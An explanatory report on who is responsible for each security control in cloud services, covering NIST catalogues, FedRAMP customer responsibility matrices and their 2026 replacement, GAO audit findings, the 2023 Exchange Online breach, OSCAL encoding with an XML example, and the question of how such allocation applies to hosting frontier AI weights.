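# Responsibility matrices in cloud security rules, and their use for protecting frontier AI weights

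## What a responsibility matrix records

A responsibility matrix is a table that lists security controls and assigns each one to the company that sells a computing service (the provider), the organisation that uses it (the customer), or both. Organisations began to need these tables when they moved their data from their own machines to rented ones. A company with servers on its own premises locks the server room, patches the software and decides who may log in. When it rents servers, the provider's staff do some of this work, and both sides need a record of who does what. Governments, auditors and industry bodies have each written their own versions. Such tables may also help to protect the weights of the most capable AI models, which are often stored on computers that the models' developers do not run.

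### Controls and catalogues

A control is a security requirement or safeguard, such as restricting physical access to servers. A control catalogue is a numbered collection of controls. Much US government practice is based on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts NIST's controls into 20 families, including access control, personnel security, incident response and supply chain risk management. Federal information systems must use these controls, and private companies may adopt them. Each organisation selects the controls that its risks and legal duties call for.

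Entry AU-4, for example, requires enough storage for audit records (the logs of who did what on a system) to meet a retention requirement, which each organisation writes into a blank in the entry. An optional enhancement, AU-4(1), requires moving the records to a different system at a frequency the organisation also fills in.

AU-4 does not name the party that must do this. In the catalogue's fifth revision, NIST removed the responsible entity from every control statement so that each control describes an outcome. The older wording named only "the organization" or "the information system", which would not have helped a cloud customer much. NIST describes three ways to implement a control. One entity can implement it for many systems, which then inherit the protection; the owner of a single system can implement it for that system alone; or the two can split the work. NIST warns that readers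 cannot tell from a control's wording which of these applies. Splitting a control also creates a risk if the division is unclear.

The values filled into a control's blanks matter too. Suppose a provider keeps its audit records for 90 days and a customer's regulator wants records kept for a year. The provider and the customer can both truthfully report that AU-4 is in place. NIST therefore tells anyone inheriting a control to compare the filled-in values, because controls with the same identifier may not give the same protection.

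### Infrastructure, platform and software services

How much a customer can do for itself depends on the type of service it rents. The standard terms for these types come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which sorts services by what the customer controls.

With an infrastructure service, the customer rents processing, storage and networks and installs whatever software it likes. The customer controls the operating system, the storage and the applications, and perhaps a few network components such as a firewall on its own virtual machine. With a platform service, the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer deploys its own applications using the provider's programming tools. The customer controls those applications and possibly some settings in their environment. With a software service, such as web-based email, the customer uses an application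 that the provider wrote and runs, and controls at most a limited set of user settings. The customer does not control the underlying physical machines in any of the three.

Each party tends to be responsible for what it controls. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), infrastructure customers must secure their own operating systems, while the provider does this for platform and software customers. In all three types of service, customers typically remain responsible for their data, accounts, devices and access rules.

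### Why the usual diagram does not settle a control

Providers usually present this division as a stack of layers, in which the provider secures the lower layers that make up the cloud and the customer secures what runs on them. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the buildings. The customer is responsible for the guest operating system, its patches, its applications and the configuration of the firewall that AWS supplies.

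Layers describe who runs each part of the system, but many controls do not belong to a single layer. AWS trains its own employees, for example, and the customer must train its own. Incident response can also involve both parties, since a break-in may start in the customer's settings and leave traces in the provider's logs. Even patching, which seems to divide by layer, depends on the product. An earlier NSA sheet, *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020), notes that duties vary by provider, service type and specific offering, so a managed virtual machine and an unmanaged one from the same company can divide the work differently.

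Customers often assume that the provider protects things they are responsible for protecting themselves, and NSA's 2024 guidance opens with this problem. One interviewee in InformationWeek's *Clearing the Clouds Around the Shared Responsibility Model* says the misunderstanding occurs "at the per service level", where development teams move too fast to check their assumptions. A team can know that responsibility is shared and still not know whether it or the provider must turn on logging for a database it has just started using.

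A responsibility matrix lists controls in rows and parties (or types of service) in columns, and each cell records a duty. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used example. Its *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) describes 207 controls, each marked for infrastructure, platform and software services as belonging to the provider, the customer or both. The markings show only typical ownership, and the Alliance expects each provider to supply the detail for its own service.

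"Shared" is the hardest marking to interpret. Panellists in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024) distinguished two kinds of shared control. In some, each side does its own work independently, as with staff training. In others, one side hands over to the other, and the work of each is useless without the other's. For example, a provider's access management system, however good, protects nothing if the customer gives every employee administrator rights. The panellists called the point of handover a grey area, especially when several vendors operate parts of one control, and a cell marked only "shared" does not show where that point is.

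### Four meanings of "responsible"

A cell can also mislead when the division of work is perfectly clear, because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

It may mean the party that performs the control. The Alliance uses "ownership" in this sense, for the job of implementing.

It may mean the party that answers for the control to a regulator or under a law, which need not be the party doing the work. The US rules for federal information systems, as NIST sets them out, cover systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf, so an agency keeps its legal obligations when it rents the machines. NSA calls both provider and customer "accountable" for securing cloud environments but does not specify to whom.

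The responsible party may be the one that must prove that the control works. NIST makes organisations responsible for both implementing controls and demonstrating that they are effective. It treats assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a control does its job, as distinct from the control itself. In a cloud, another party often holds the evidence. The Alliance's scheme makes the provider solely responsible for data-centre security, but the customer should still verify the provider's compliance. NSA notes that customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure themselves, so they rely on reports from independent assessors.

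Finally, the "responsible party" may mean the one that pays if the control fails. Contracts, liability law and insurance usually determine who pays, and a table of who implements each control doesn't have to include this.

Suppose a hospital keeps patient records with a provider, and a guard at the provider's building lets a thief in. Controlling physical access was the provider's job, and an auditor's report on the provider was supposed to supply the proof that it was done. But the hospital may have to answer to the privacy regulator, and the contract may limit what the provider owes to a few months' fees, leaving the hospital with most of the loss. A matrix with "provider" in the cell for physical access would be correct, but the hospital could read it and still not expect to face the regulator or bear that loss.

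### A worked example: encrypting stored data

"Encrypt stored data" covers at least four duties, though it looks like a single row: supplying the encryption, choosing its settings (whether it is on, which algorithm it uses and how long the key is), holding the keys, and logging each use of them. The keys matter most, since anyone who has both the encrypted file and its key can read it.

In the strictest arrangement for an infrastructure service, the customer encrypts its files on its own premises, keeps the keys there and uploads only the encrypted files. An intruder who reaches the stored files then has no key to decrypt them. However, according to *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), by NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, this method is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because services other than plain storage need to read the data to process it.

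So customers often compromise by using the provider's key management system. They choose the type and size of key, the schedule for replacing it and the rules on access, while the provider stores the key and runs the encryption. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Choosing the Right Key Responsibility Model* (2026) states that the provider can still decrypt the data under this arrangement. That is true even when the customer generates the key and imports it, an option that vendors sell as "bring your own key". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Key Responsibility Models* (2025) notes that vendors use such terms inconsistently.

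In a typical software service, the provider does nearly everything, including creating, storing and replacing the keys, which the customer usually never sees. The table shows who performs each duty under the three arrangements.

| Duty | Infrastructure service, customer encrypts before uploading | Infrastructure service, customer-managed keys in the provider's system | Software service, provider-managed keys |
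|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the encryption | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Choosing the setting | Customer | Customer, from the provider's options | Provider; the customer may at most switch it on |
| Holding the keys | Customer | Provider stores them; customer decides who may use them | Provider |
| Logging their use | Customer | Provider records; customer reviews | Provider; the customer may be unable to see the log |

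The last row is the easiest to overlook. AWS offers keys that the customer manages, keys that AWS manages in the customer's account, and keys that AWS owns. Customers can read the usage records for the first two types. They cannot audit the use of keys that AWS owns, change the access policy for those keys or delete them. NSA and CISA advise organisations to check periodically where, how and by whom their keys are used, and a customer relying on AWS-owned keys cannot follow that advice. If a regulator also requires the customer to show who used a key, the customer has to do so without access to the usage records.

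The type of service also doesn't determine who is responsible for what. NSA and CISA point out that the key system can be of a different type from the storage it protects. For example, a customer might use a software service but keep the keys on a dedicated device that it rents as infrastructure and runs itself. A matrix with one cell for "encryption, software service" would then list the wrong party for the keys.

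### Frontier weights on other companies' machines

Frontier weights are the learned parameters of the most capable AI models, stored as very large files of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training and without the restrictions the developer places on its own service. Training and running these models takes many specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, and many developers rent these from a host, meaning any company that operates the computers or the building where the weights are kept. Developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies' platforms, which can put more copies in those companies' data centres. The research organisation RAND has graded protection for weights by how capable an attacker it should stop, but such grades do not by themselves divide the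 work between developer and host. The encryption example applies only partly to weights. A developer can hold the keys to the stored file, but running the model requires the weights in a form that the chips can compute with, and those chips are in the host's building.

### Five questions for any scheme

The schemes that allocate controls differ in purpose and legal force. Five questions make them comparable.

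1. Who writes the allocation? It may be a regulator, an industry body, the provider alone, or the two parties in a negotiated contract. In ordinary cloud services, NSA directs customers to the provider's documentation and terms of service, so the party with the most to gain from a narrow reading of its own duties often holds the pen.

2. How finely does it divide duties? "Encryption: shared" and the four rows above concern the same control, but only the four rows tell an engineer what to do.

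3. Who checks it? The customer may inspect the provider, an independent assessor may do so for many customers at once, or the provider may simply attest to its own work. It also matters whether anyone checks the customer's half.

4. How does it pass down a chain? Providers have suppliers of their own. NSA and CISA describe cases in which one cloud provider uses another's key management system and the customer may not know how the two divide the work. A matrix with two columns has no place for the second company.

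5. What follows a breach of it? A party that neglects its duty may lose a certificate, owe damages, face a regulator, or suffer no consequence at all. Somebody also has to notice. Providers, NSA warns, are not responsible for detecting the exploitation of cloud resources that a customer's own mistake exposed.

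## FedRAMP: inherited controls and the customer responsibility matrix

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security rules for cloud services that US federal agencies use. The White House budget office created it in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) now runs it. Many agencies can rely on a single assessment of a provider. Agencies may use a cloud service within FedRAMP's scope only if it holds a FedRAMP certification, called an authorisation until 2026.

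A certification does not mean that a service is secure enough for a particular use. As FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* explains, each agency must read the provider's material, decide whether the service suits its purpose and authorise its own system. The provider hires and pays an independent assessor to check the material and test whether the service works as described.

This reuse depends on inheritance. NIST classes a control's implementation as common, system-specific or hybrid. When an agency runs an application on rented servers, the application inherits the data centre's locks as a common control. The application's own login rules are system-specific, and incident response is usually hybrid.

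### From the security plan to the matrix

In FedRAMP's Rev5 process, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, the provider first writes a system security plan. Appendix A of the plan covers every control that applies at the service's impact level, which reflects how much harm a breach could do. For each control, the provider fills in the blanks, describes how it implements the control and marks where the control originates. FedRAMP's (2023) template for high-impact systems has seven labels for the origin.

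| Label | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider corporate | Provider, through company-wide systems | Address lookup on the company network |
| Service provider system specific | Provider, for this service alone | Intrusion detection that exists only on the service's platform |
| Service provider hybrid | Provider, through both | Company-wide network scans plus scans of the service's databases |
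| Configured by customer | Customer, by changing a setting | Entering the organisation's range of network addresses |
| Provided by customer | Customer, by adding hardware or software | A single sign-on system for two-factor login |
| Shared | Provider and customer, each in part | Security training, which both must give |
| Inherited | Another provider with a FedRAMP authorisation | Physical controls that a software provider takes from an infrastructure provider |

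The provider does both parts of the work for a "service provider hybrid" control, so the label is easy to misread. Controls that are hybrid from the agency's point of view are labeled "configured by customer", "provided by customer" or "shared". The form's "responsible role" field is for the provider's employee who can best answer questions about the control.

The provider then fills in Appendix J, a workbook with two parts. The Control Implementation Summary shows who handles each control. The customer responsibility matrix (CRM) explains what the customer inherits and what it must do. An agency requests these documents with the rest of the provider's package and uses them to find the controls for which it has a primary or shared duty. It then writes its own security plan, which should mark every control as implemented by the agency or inherited from the provider.

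### What one system may inherit from another

A provider may inherit controls only from services that FedRAMP has authorised. If a software provider pays an unauthorised company to monitor its logs, the provider remains fully responsible for the monitoring control.

A provider also cannot fully inherit the first control in each family, such as AC-1 or PE-1, which requires a policy and procedures. A software company that owns no data centres can inherit the guards and locks, but it must still describe its own part in PE-1. FedRAMP accepts that this part may be minimal.

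The template also specifies who tests each control. If a provider offers a control as fully inheritable, the assessor must validate that customers can inherit it. If customers can inherit it only under certain conditions, the provider must describe them and the assessor must validate those conditions too. For a shared control, the assessor tests the provider's part. The agency must implement, document and test its own part, and the provider has no duty to have that part tested. Checking where the two parts meet therefore falls to the agency, which FedRAMP expects to assess how the service fits into its own system.

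The template gives conflicting instructions on how much to write about an inherited control. In one place FedRAMP tells the provider to state what functionality it inherits, but in another it tells software and platform providers that inherit from an infrastructure service to write only "Inherited". A provider that follows the shorter instruction gives agencies the name of another company but doesn't describe what that company does.

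### Three controls through three layers

The government version of Atlassian's work-tracking software runs on AWS, so an agency that builds a help desk on it depends on both companies. Atlassian publishes a condensed customer responsibility matrix, which divides responsibility for physical access (PE-3), account management (AC-2) and key management (SC-12) as shown below. The cells about each company's own staff are inferences from how such services work.

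| Control | AWS | Atlassian | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Guards the buildings | Passes on the inherited control | No duty |
| Account management | Manages its own staff's accounts | Manages its own staff's accounts; supplies a first administrator account, a sign-on connection and logs | Manages all its users' accounts |
| Key management | Not mentioned | Performs the control | No duty |

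For physical access, the agency can write "inherited" in its plan and do nothing more. It relies, through Atlassian, on an assessment of AWS's buildings. Esri, a mapping company, has no physical-access rows in the CRM for its ArcGIS Online service. Esri states in some other rows that customers can inherit a control, so a reader has to work out what a missing row means.

The agency is responsible for most account management, and Atlassian sets specific deadlines for it. The agency must notify its account managers within eight hours when a user leaves or moves, and within 24 hours when an account is no longer needed. It must review all accounts every year and disable the account of anyone who poses a significant risk within an hour. An engineer could act on these entries directly, but they cover only the agency's own users. An Atlassian engineer or AWS technician with enough access might also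 be able to reach the data, and the controls on those people appear in other companies' plans.

Esri's matrix has no AC-2 row, although its customers also manage their own accounts. It lists those duties under AC-3, where customers manage access and roles, and IA-5, where they set up users and manage their passwords and other login credentials.

Key management is harder to trace. In Atlassian's entry, the provider holds the keys, as is usual for a software service. Databricks (2024), a data-analysis service on AWS, makes customers responsible for their own keys if they choose to manage them. But it lists this duty under SA-9(6), a control about acquiring services, and marks it as an extra Defense Department requirement. Esri's encryption rows require only that the customer's software use approved protocols when it connects, and do not cover who holds the keys to stored data.

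Providers also disagree about duties that should not vary much between products. FedRAMP uses security training as its example of a shared control. Esri and Databricks require customers to train their own users, while Atlassian's page lists no customer responsibility for any control in the training family. Atlassian's full matrix, which customers can request, may be more precise, but an agency that relied on the public page could wrongly conclude that Atlassian trains the agency's staff.

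GSA had to correct the matrix for its own platform service, cloud.gov. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) lists 14 changes, nine of which altered whether customers could inherit a control. Three entries went from "partial" to "no", including those for penetration testing and AC-2(5), which covers logging out after inactivity. For these controls, agencies using the earlier version would have expected cloud.gov to do part of a job that was entirely theirs. The update also corrected "credentials" to "encryption" under SC-13.

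A matrix entry may be correct for only one way of using a service. The *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model* makes cloud.gov responsible for updating the language runtime if the customer uses one of cloud.gov's standard software packages. Customers who supply their own package must update the runtime themselves, and those who supply their own container must also update the operating system inside it.

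### The 2026 rules and the future of the CRM

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026, and they took effect on 4 July. They apply to both Rev5 and FedRAMP 20x, the process that will replace Rev5. Under 20x, providers show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, using automated measurements where possible, and do not have to describe how they implement each NIST control.

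The rules replace most of the provider's security plan with two documents. The first, set out in FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026), summarises the service, its information flows and the outside resources it uses. In the second, set out in FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), the provider explains how it follows each rule, or why it does not, and includes the independent assessor's findings. Rev5 providers must also record how they address each control, including anything they inherit from another cloud service. Providers must supply both documents in human-readable form and in machine-readable JSON.

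Customers get their instructions from a separate guide. Under FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026), a provider must explain how to set up, use and close the top-level administrator accounts that control the whole service. It must also explain the security settings that only those accounts can change. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that providers cover other privileged accounts, start those accounts on secure settings and publish the guide.

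The guide covers much of what the old labels called "configured by customer", but many duties in the published CRMs are not settings. Databricks customers must train staff and report incidents, and Atlassian customers must review accounts every year. A provider could meet the minimum requirements for the guide without mentioning any of these duties.

FedRAMP has changed its position on whether the Secure Configuration Guide replaces the CRM. Under FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration* (November 2025), the configuration guidance supplemented the CRM, and Rev5 providers had to keep both. But FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (16 June 2026) states that the guide replaces both parts of the Appendix J workbook. The new 20x package has no CRM, and Rev5 providers will stop using theirs as they move to the new documents.

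FedRAMP's documents are less clear about Rev5. Under its rule on the Certification Package Overview, the Overview replaces the Rev5 security plan "not including appendices", and the CRM is in an appendix. But FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* lists the plan and its appendices together as older material that the Overview and the Security Decision Record replace. The rules for the three new documents do not mention the CRM, so the June notice is the clearest statement that the CRM is ending. Rev5 customers will probably still receive CRMs during the transition.

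| Requirement | Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Configuration Guide | Since 1 March 2026; grace period ended 1 July 2026 | Same |
| Security Decision Record, new applicants | 1 January 2027 | 4 July 2026 |
| Security Decision Record, existing providers | 1 August 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Existing providers have a further grace period for the Security Decision Record, until the first independent assessment that starts after the date in the table. The June notice had given Rev5 providers less time, until their first assessment completed after 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Existing ones will remain active until at least 31 December 2028, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions.

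FedRAMP is also removing most of the values it set for the blanks in Rev5 controls, and providers will now set and publish their own. FedRAMP argues that providers treated its minimums as targets. For example, if it required a task every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days, even where their commercial service did the task daily. The change may improve security, but it gives agencies more values to compare when they inherit a control.

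The case for dropping the CRM is that providers can explain safe use better without a control-by-control template. But agencies must still mark every control in their own plans as implemented or inherited. FedRAMP says it will work with agencies on standard baselines that clearly separate provider and agency responsibilities. Until those exist, agencies will have to work out more of the division that the CRM provided.

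### How agencies performed their part

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested how agencies handled this division. *Cloud Security* (2023) covers 15 cloud systems at the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. GAO's auditors compared security plans, contracts and other documents with six practices from federal guidance, and interviewed officials. The figures below are the number of systems that received each rating.

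| Practice | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the agency's and provider's responsibilities | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Documenting access policies | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Documenting incident procedures | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Defining security measures in the service agreement | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Meeting FedRAMP requirements | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Monitoring security continuously | 3 | 12 | 0 |

Agencies were much better at documenting who was responsible than at checking that the work was done. They fully reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for only six of the 15 systems. Agriculture gave no evidence of reviewing them for any of its three systems. Homeland Security's plan for one system required the department to assess its own controls every year, but it had last done so in June 2020 and planned the next assessment for 2023.

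In the one incomplete allocation, Treasury had recorded its own duties for a software service but not all of the provider's. It had also not recorded whether it planned to use tools to find vulnerabilities in that system, and GAO attributed this partly to the unclear division of responsibilities.

GAO chose the agencies deliberately, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the government. The ratings also depended on documents, and an agency might have read a provider's report without recording it. Some officials told GAO that they had not thought it necessary to document their monitoring. An agency could also score high for defining responsibilities without GAO finding that it had divided them correctly.

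Officials also relied heavily on the certification. All 15 systems used an authorised provider, but only eight had contracts that fully required the provider to comply with FedRAMP's requirements. Treasury officials thought such terms unnecessary because they had bought authorised services, and officials at Homeland Security and Labor considered the FedRAMP process sufficient. GAO replied that federal policy explicitly calls for the contract terms. Some agencies said they were too small as customers to get a provider to change its standard service agreement.

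GAO made 35 recommendations. Homeland Security agreed with them, and the other three departments neither agreed nor disagreed. The departments made many fixes. According to GAO, Agriculture showed in 2024 and 2025 that it had begun reviewing provider reports and audit logs. By April 2026, nine recommendations were still not fully implemented, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

In that later review, GAO examined eight systems at four other agencies and found that three had full continuous monitoring. It did not rate how well the agencies had defined responsibilities. When GAO asked the Department of Veterans Affairs for evidence of incident testing, officials said the provider owned and operated both systems under review and that they could not supply the provider's documentation.

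### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Better monitoring by agencies would have done little to prevent the 2023 break-in at Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese state, accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*.

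After a user logs in to a service like this, the identity system issues a token, a short signed message that the mail service accepts as proof of the login. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens. Storm-0558 had obtained a 2016 Microsoft key meant for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's token checks let the key work for organisations' accounts too. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated, as saying this opened "essentially any Exchange Online account". When the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had stolen the key.

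An agency could have carried out every customer duty described above and still had its email stolen. Removing old accounts and requiring two-factor login do not help when an attacker can forge proof that a login has already happened. Customers could not replace Microsoft's key or repair its token check, though they might at best have noticed the intruder by reviewing their logs. In FedRAMP's terms, both failures were in provider controls, so a correct CRM would have assigned the customer no duties for them. Reading the provider's security reports would have helped only if Microsoft or its assessor had already found and reported the flaw.

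The US Cyber Safety Review Board held Microsoft responsible for the 2023 Exchange hack, concluding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). FedRAMP has no contracts with providers and no legal power over them, so it can penalize such failures only by revoking a certification. Revoking one for an email service that many agencies depend on would also disrupt those agencies.

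Microsoft responded with a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to remove outdated technology and improve its basic security.

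## Writing control allocation in machine-readable form

People had to read cloud.gov's matrix to find the errors others had made in it. NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) to write the same information as data, so that software can do part of the comparing. OSCAL is a set of standard file structures for describing controls, how a system implements them and how assessors test them. Iorga explains in *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models* that OSCAL files can use XML, JSON or YAML, three text formats that programs read easily, and that software can turn the files back into ordinary documents.

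A program cannot determine whether "partial" in one provider's spreadsheet means the same as "shared" in another's. OSCAL instead gives each piece of information a fixed name and place.

### The layers of OSCAL

NIST arranges OSCAL in three layers, each of which builds on the one before it.

| Layer | File | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalogue | A full collection of controls |
| Control | Profile | The controls selected for a purpose, such as a FedRAMP baseline |
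| Implementation | Component definition | How one product can meet particular controls |
| Implementation | System security plan | How one system meets the controls in its profile |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | What the assessor will test |
| Assessment | Assessment results | What the assessor found |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Open risks and the schedule for fixing them |

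The OSCAL Foundation, a non-profit group that supports the language, lists an eighth file type, which maps the controls in one catalogue to those in another.

A security plan file imports a profile, which imports a catalogue, and the assessor's files import the security plan. A program can therefore trace an assessor's finding back to the original control.

Suppliers write component definitions so that their customers don't have to describe the same product repeatedly. Platform One's *Big Bang* (2022), a file from a US Defense Department software programme, describes Istio, a tool that manages traffic between the parts of an application. A team that installs Istio can use such a description when writing its own security plan.

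OSCAL can represent frameworks other than NIST's catalogue. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) lists among them the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, payment-card rules, auditors' SOC 2 reports and the EU's financial-sector rules. The same structure could represent a responsibility matrix for protecting frontier AI weights.

### Four statements and their identifiers

The system security plan records the allocation. Under each control, it has an entry for every component that helps meet that control, and each entry can contain four kinds of statement about how the provider and customer divide responsibility. The definitions below follow NIST's *System Security Plan Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index*.

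| Field | Whose plan | What it records | What it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `provided` | Provider's | A capability that the customer may inherit | Nothing |
| `responsibility` | Provider's | Work that the customer must do | A `provided` statement |
| `inherited` | Customer's | A capability that the customer relies on | The provider's `provided` statement |
| `satisfied` | Customer's | How the customer does the work | The provider's `responsibility` statement |

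The provider puts its two kinds of statement inside an `export` field, which marks them as text for customers. Each statement has a UUID, an identifier that no other statement should share. The customer copies this identifier into its own plan to link the plan to the provider's statement.

A `responsibility` can link to a capability that the provider supplies, but the link is optional. *Leveraged Authorizations and Customer Responsibilities* (Ruf, 2020), a NIST guide revised in 2023, distinguishes duties that come with an inherited capability from gaps that the provider leaves to the customer. For example, if the customer must configure a login system that the provider supplies, the `responsibility` links to that system, but if the provider supplies no login system, the `responsibility` has no link.

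The customer's plan must also identify the provider's system. OSCAL uses the term "leveraged authorisation" for cases where one authorised system runs on top of another that has its own authorisation. The customer records the provider's name, the date the provider's system was authorised and, where possible, a link to that system's plan. The customer also lists the provider's system as a component and includes the component's identifier from the provider's plan.

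Only a system that the customer's system runs on counts as a leveraged authorisation. If a software service runs on rented servers and also calls a separate company's identity service, Ruf treats the servers as a leveraged authorisation but not the identity service, even if the identity service has its own authorisation. The software provider describes the identity service as a component of its own system.

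All this works best when the customer can open the provider's plan, in which case, Ruf writes, nobody needs a CRM. But he considers it typical of FedRAMP that the provider has an OSCAL plan the customer is not allowed to see. The provider then supplies a CRM in OSCAL, which gives the customer the exported statements without the rest of the plan. NIST has drafted a separate file type for such statements, but its *Shared Responsibility Model XML Format Reference* labels it a prototype for evaluation, and the OSCAL Foundation does not include it in its list of eight file types.

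### One control in two plans

In the earlier case, a provider keeps audit records for 90 days, but the customer's regulator wants them kept for a year. The relevant control is AU-11, audit record retention. This simplified fragment uses short identifiers instead of UUIDs and leaves out some fields.

```xml
<!-- PROVIDER'S PLAN -->
<implemented-requirement control-id="au-11">
  <by-component component-uuid="P-logs">
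    <description><p>Keeps audit records for 90 days.</p></description>
    <export>
      <!-- What the customer may inherit -->
      <provided uuid="P-1">
        <description><p>Storage of audit records for 90 days.</p></description>
      </provided>
      <!-- The duty that comes with P-1 -->
      <responsibility uuid="P-2" provided-uuid="P-1">
        <description><p>Copy any records needed for longer.</p></description>
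      </responsibility>
    </export>
  </by-component>
</implemented-requirement>

<!-- CUSTOMER'S PLAN -->
<implemented-requirement control-id="au-11">
  <by-component component-uuid="C-logs">
    <description><p>Keeps audit records for one year.</p></description>
    <!-- Relies on P-1 -->
    <inherited uuid="C-1" provided-uuid="P-1">
      <description><p>The provider's 90-day storage.</p></description>
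    </inherited>
    <!-- Answers P-2 -->
    <satisfied uuid="C-2" responsibility-uuid="P-2">
      <description><p>A nightly job copies records to our archive.</p></description>
    </satisfied>
  </by-component>
</implemented-requirement>
```

A matrix cell would have read "AU-11: shared". The fragment specifies what each party does and where the provider's work stops, but only because the provider chose to write a precise duty. The text of P-2 could have been "customer is responsible for retention" and still been valid OSCAL.

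### Errors that software can find

With both plans, a program can compare identifiers and a few other fields.

| Fault | What the program looks for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered responsibility | A duty with no matching `satisfied` statement | The customer never mentions P-2 |
| Broken link | An identifier that the provider's plan does not contain | The provider has deleted P-1 |
| Withdrawn service | A provider's system with the status "disposition", OSCAL's term for no longer operational | The log service has closed |
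| Different values | Different entries in the same control's blanks | 90 days and one year |

To find unanswered responsibilities, the program must first work out the set *A* of responsibilities that apply, which are those attached to capabilities the customer inherits and those that stand alone. If *S* is the set that the customer's plan answers, the unanswered ones are *A* − *S*. The customer can leave a responsibility unanswered if it is attached to an optional capability that the customer does not use.

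The checks NIST builds into the format don't include this one. If a `responsibility` points to a `provided` statement, NIST's rules require that statement to exist, but NIST lists no equivalent rule for the identifiers in `inherited` and `satisfied`. A customer's file could therefore pass NIST's checks even if it doesn't address P-2 or cites a statement that doesn't exist, so someone has to write an additional test to catch these errors.

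A lost certification is harder to detect than a closed service. The customer's plan records the date the provider was authorised, but the entry has no dedicated field for the date the authorisation ended. A program would have to look up the provider's current status elsewhere, for example in FedRAMP's public marketplace.

A change can also go unnoticed when the identifier stays the same. NIST wants an identifier to stay with the same subject when the document changes, so the provider could cut its storage period from 90 days to 30 and keep the identifier P-1. The customer's link would still work, and a program that checks only links would report no problem. The customer needs a program that also compares the wording with the previous version.

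### Errors that it cannot find

The `satisfied` field contains whatever the customer writes. If the nightly copying job stopped six months ago, C-2 looks the same as it did when the job worked. Or the job might run every night but send the records to an archive that the main system's administrators can erase. An intruder with an administrator's account could then delete both copies, so the control would fail even though every link was valid.

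A program also cannot find a duty that nobody wrote down, or a failure in the provider's own controls, such as the failures that led to the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion.

Assessment results can help, since an assessor can record in OSCAL that a test of the archive failed. NIST also argues that structured files can be used to detect a change anywhere in a system's documentation and trigger a new assessment. But somebody still has to choose and run a test that would expose the weakness.

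In GAO's audit, agencies were much better at defining responsibilities than at monitoring them, which suggests that checking for unaddressed duties would help with the smaller problem. Linked plans might still expose some mistakes in how responsibilities were defined.

### The federal format rules

The White House budget office's memorandum M-24-15 made machine-readable files federal policy. *OSCAL Cliff Notes for Business and Technical Leaders*, a guide by the consultancy Pivot Point Security, dates the memorandum to July 2024 and describes a two-year timetable for agencies to adopt OSCAL. In a May preview of its rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) summarised their duty as ensuring that their compliance and inventory tools can produce and take in files in the formats FedRAMP identifies, including at least OSCAL and JSON.

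Pairing JSON with OSCAL is slightly odd, because OSCAL can itself be written in JSON. JSON specifies only a file's syntax, so two JSON files can have entirely different fields. OSCAL also specifies the fields and their meanings.

The duty also applies to the agencies' tools, and does not oblige a provider to write its security plan in OSCAL. FedRAMP's *Developer Data Bytes* (2023) still showed developers how to record leveraged authorisations in OSCAL. Under the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, however, providers must supply JSON files that match FedRAMP's own schemas rather than OSCAL's. A schema specifies which fields a file must have and what kind of value each one takes. FedRAMP describes its schemas as "lightweight and flexible", a minimum to which providers may add.

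Providers had objected to heavier demands. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed machine-readable packages for Rev5 services. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), a significant majority of the comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of converting old material, and nearly all commenters wanted more time. In March FedRAMP planned to require comprehensive machine-readable data only from Class D, the class for high-impact systems, and to accept simpler structured text from the others. The June rules instead require a JSON Security Decision Record for Classes B, C and D, but require only short summaries of how the provider addresses each Rev5 control.

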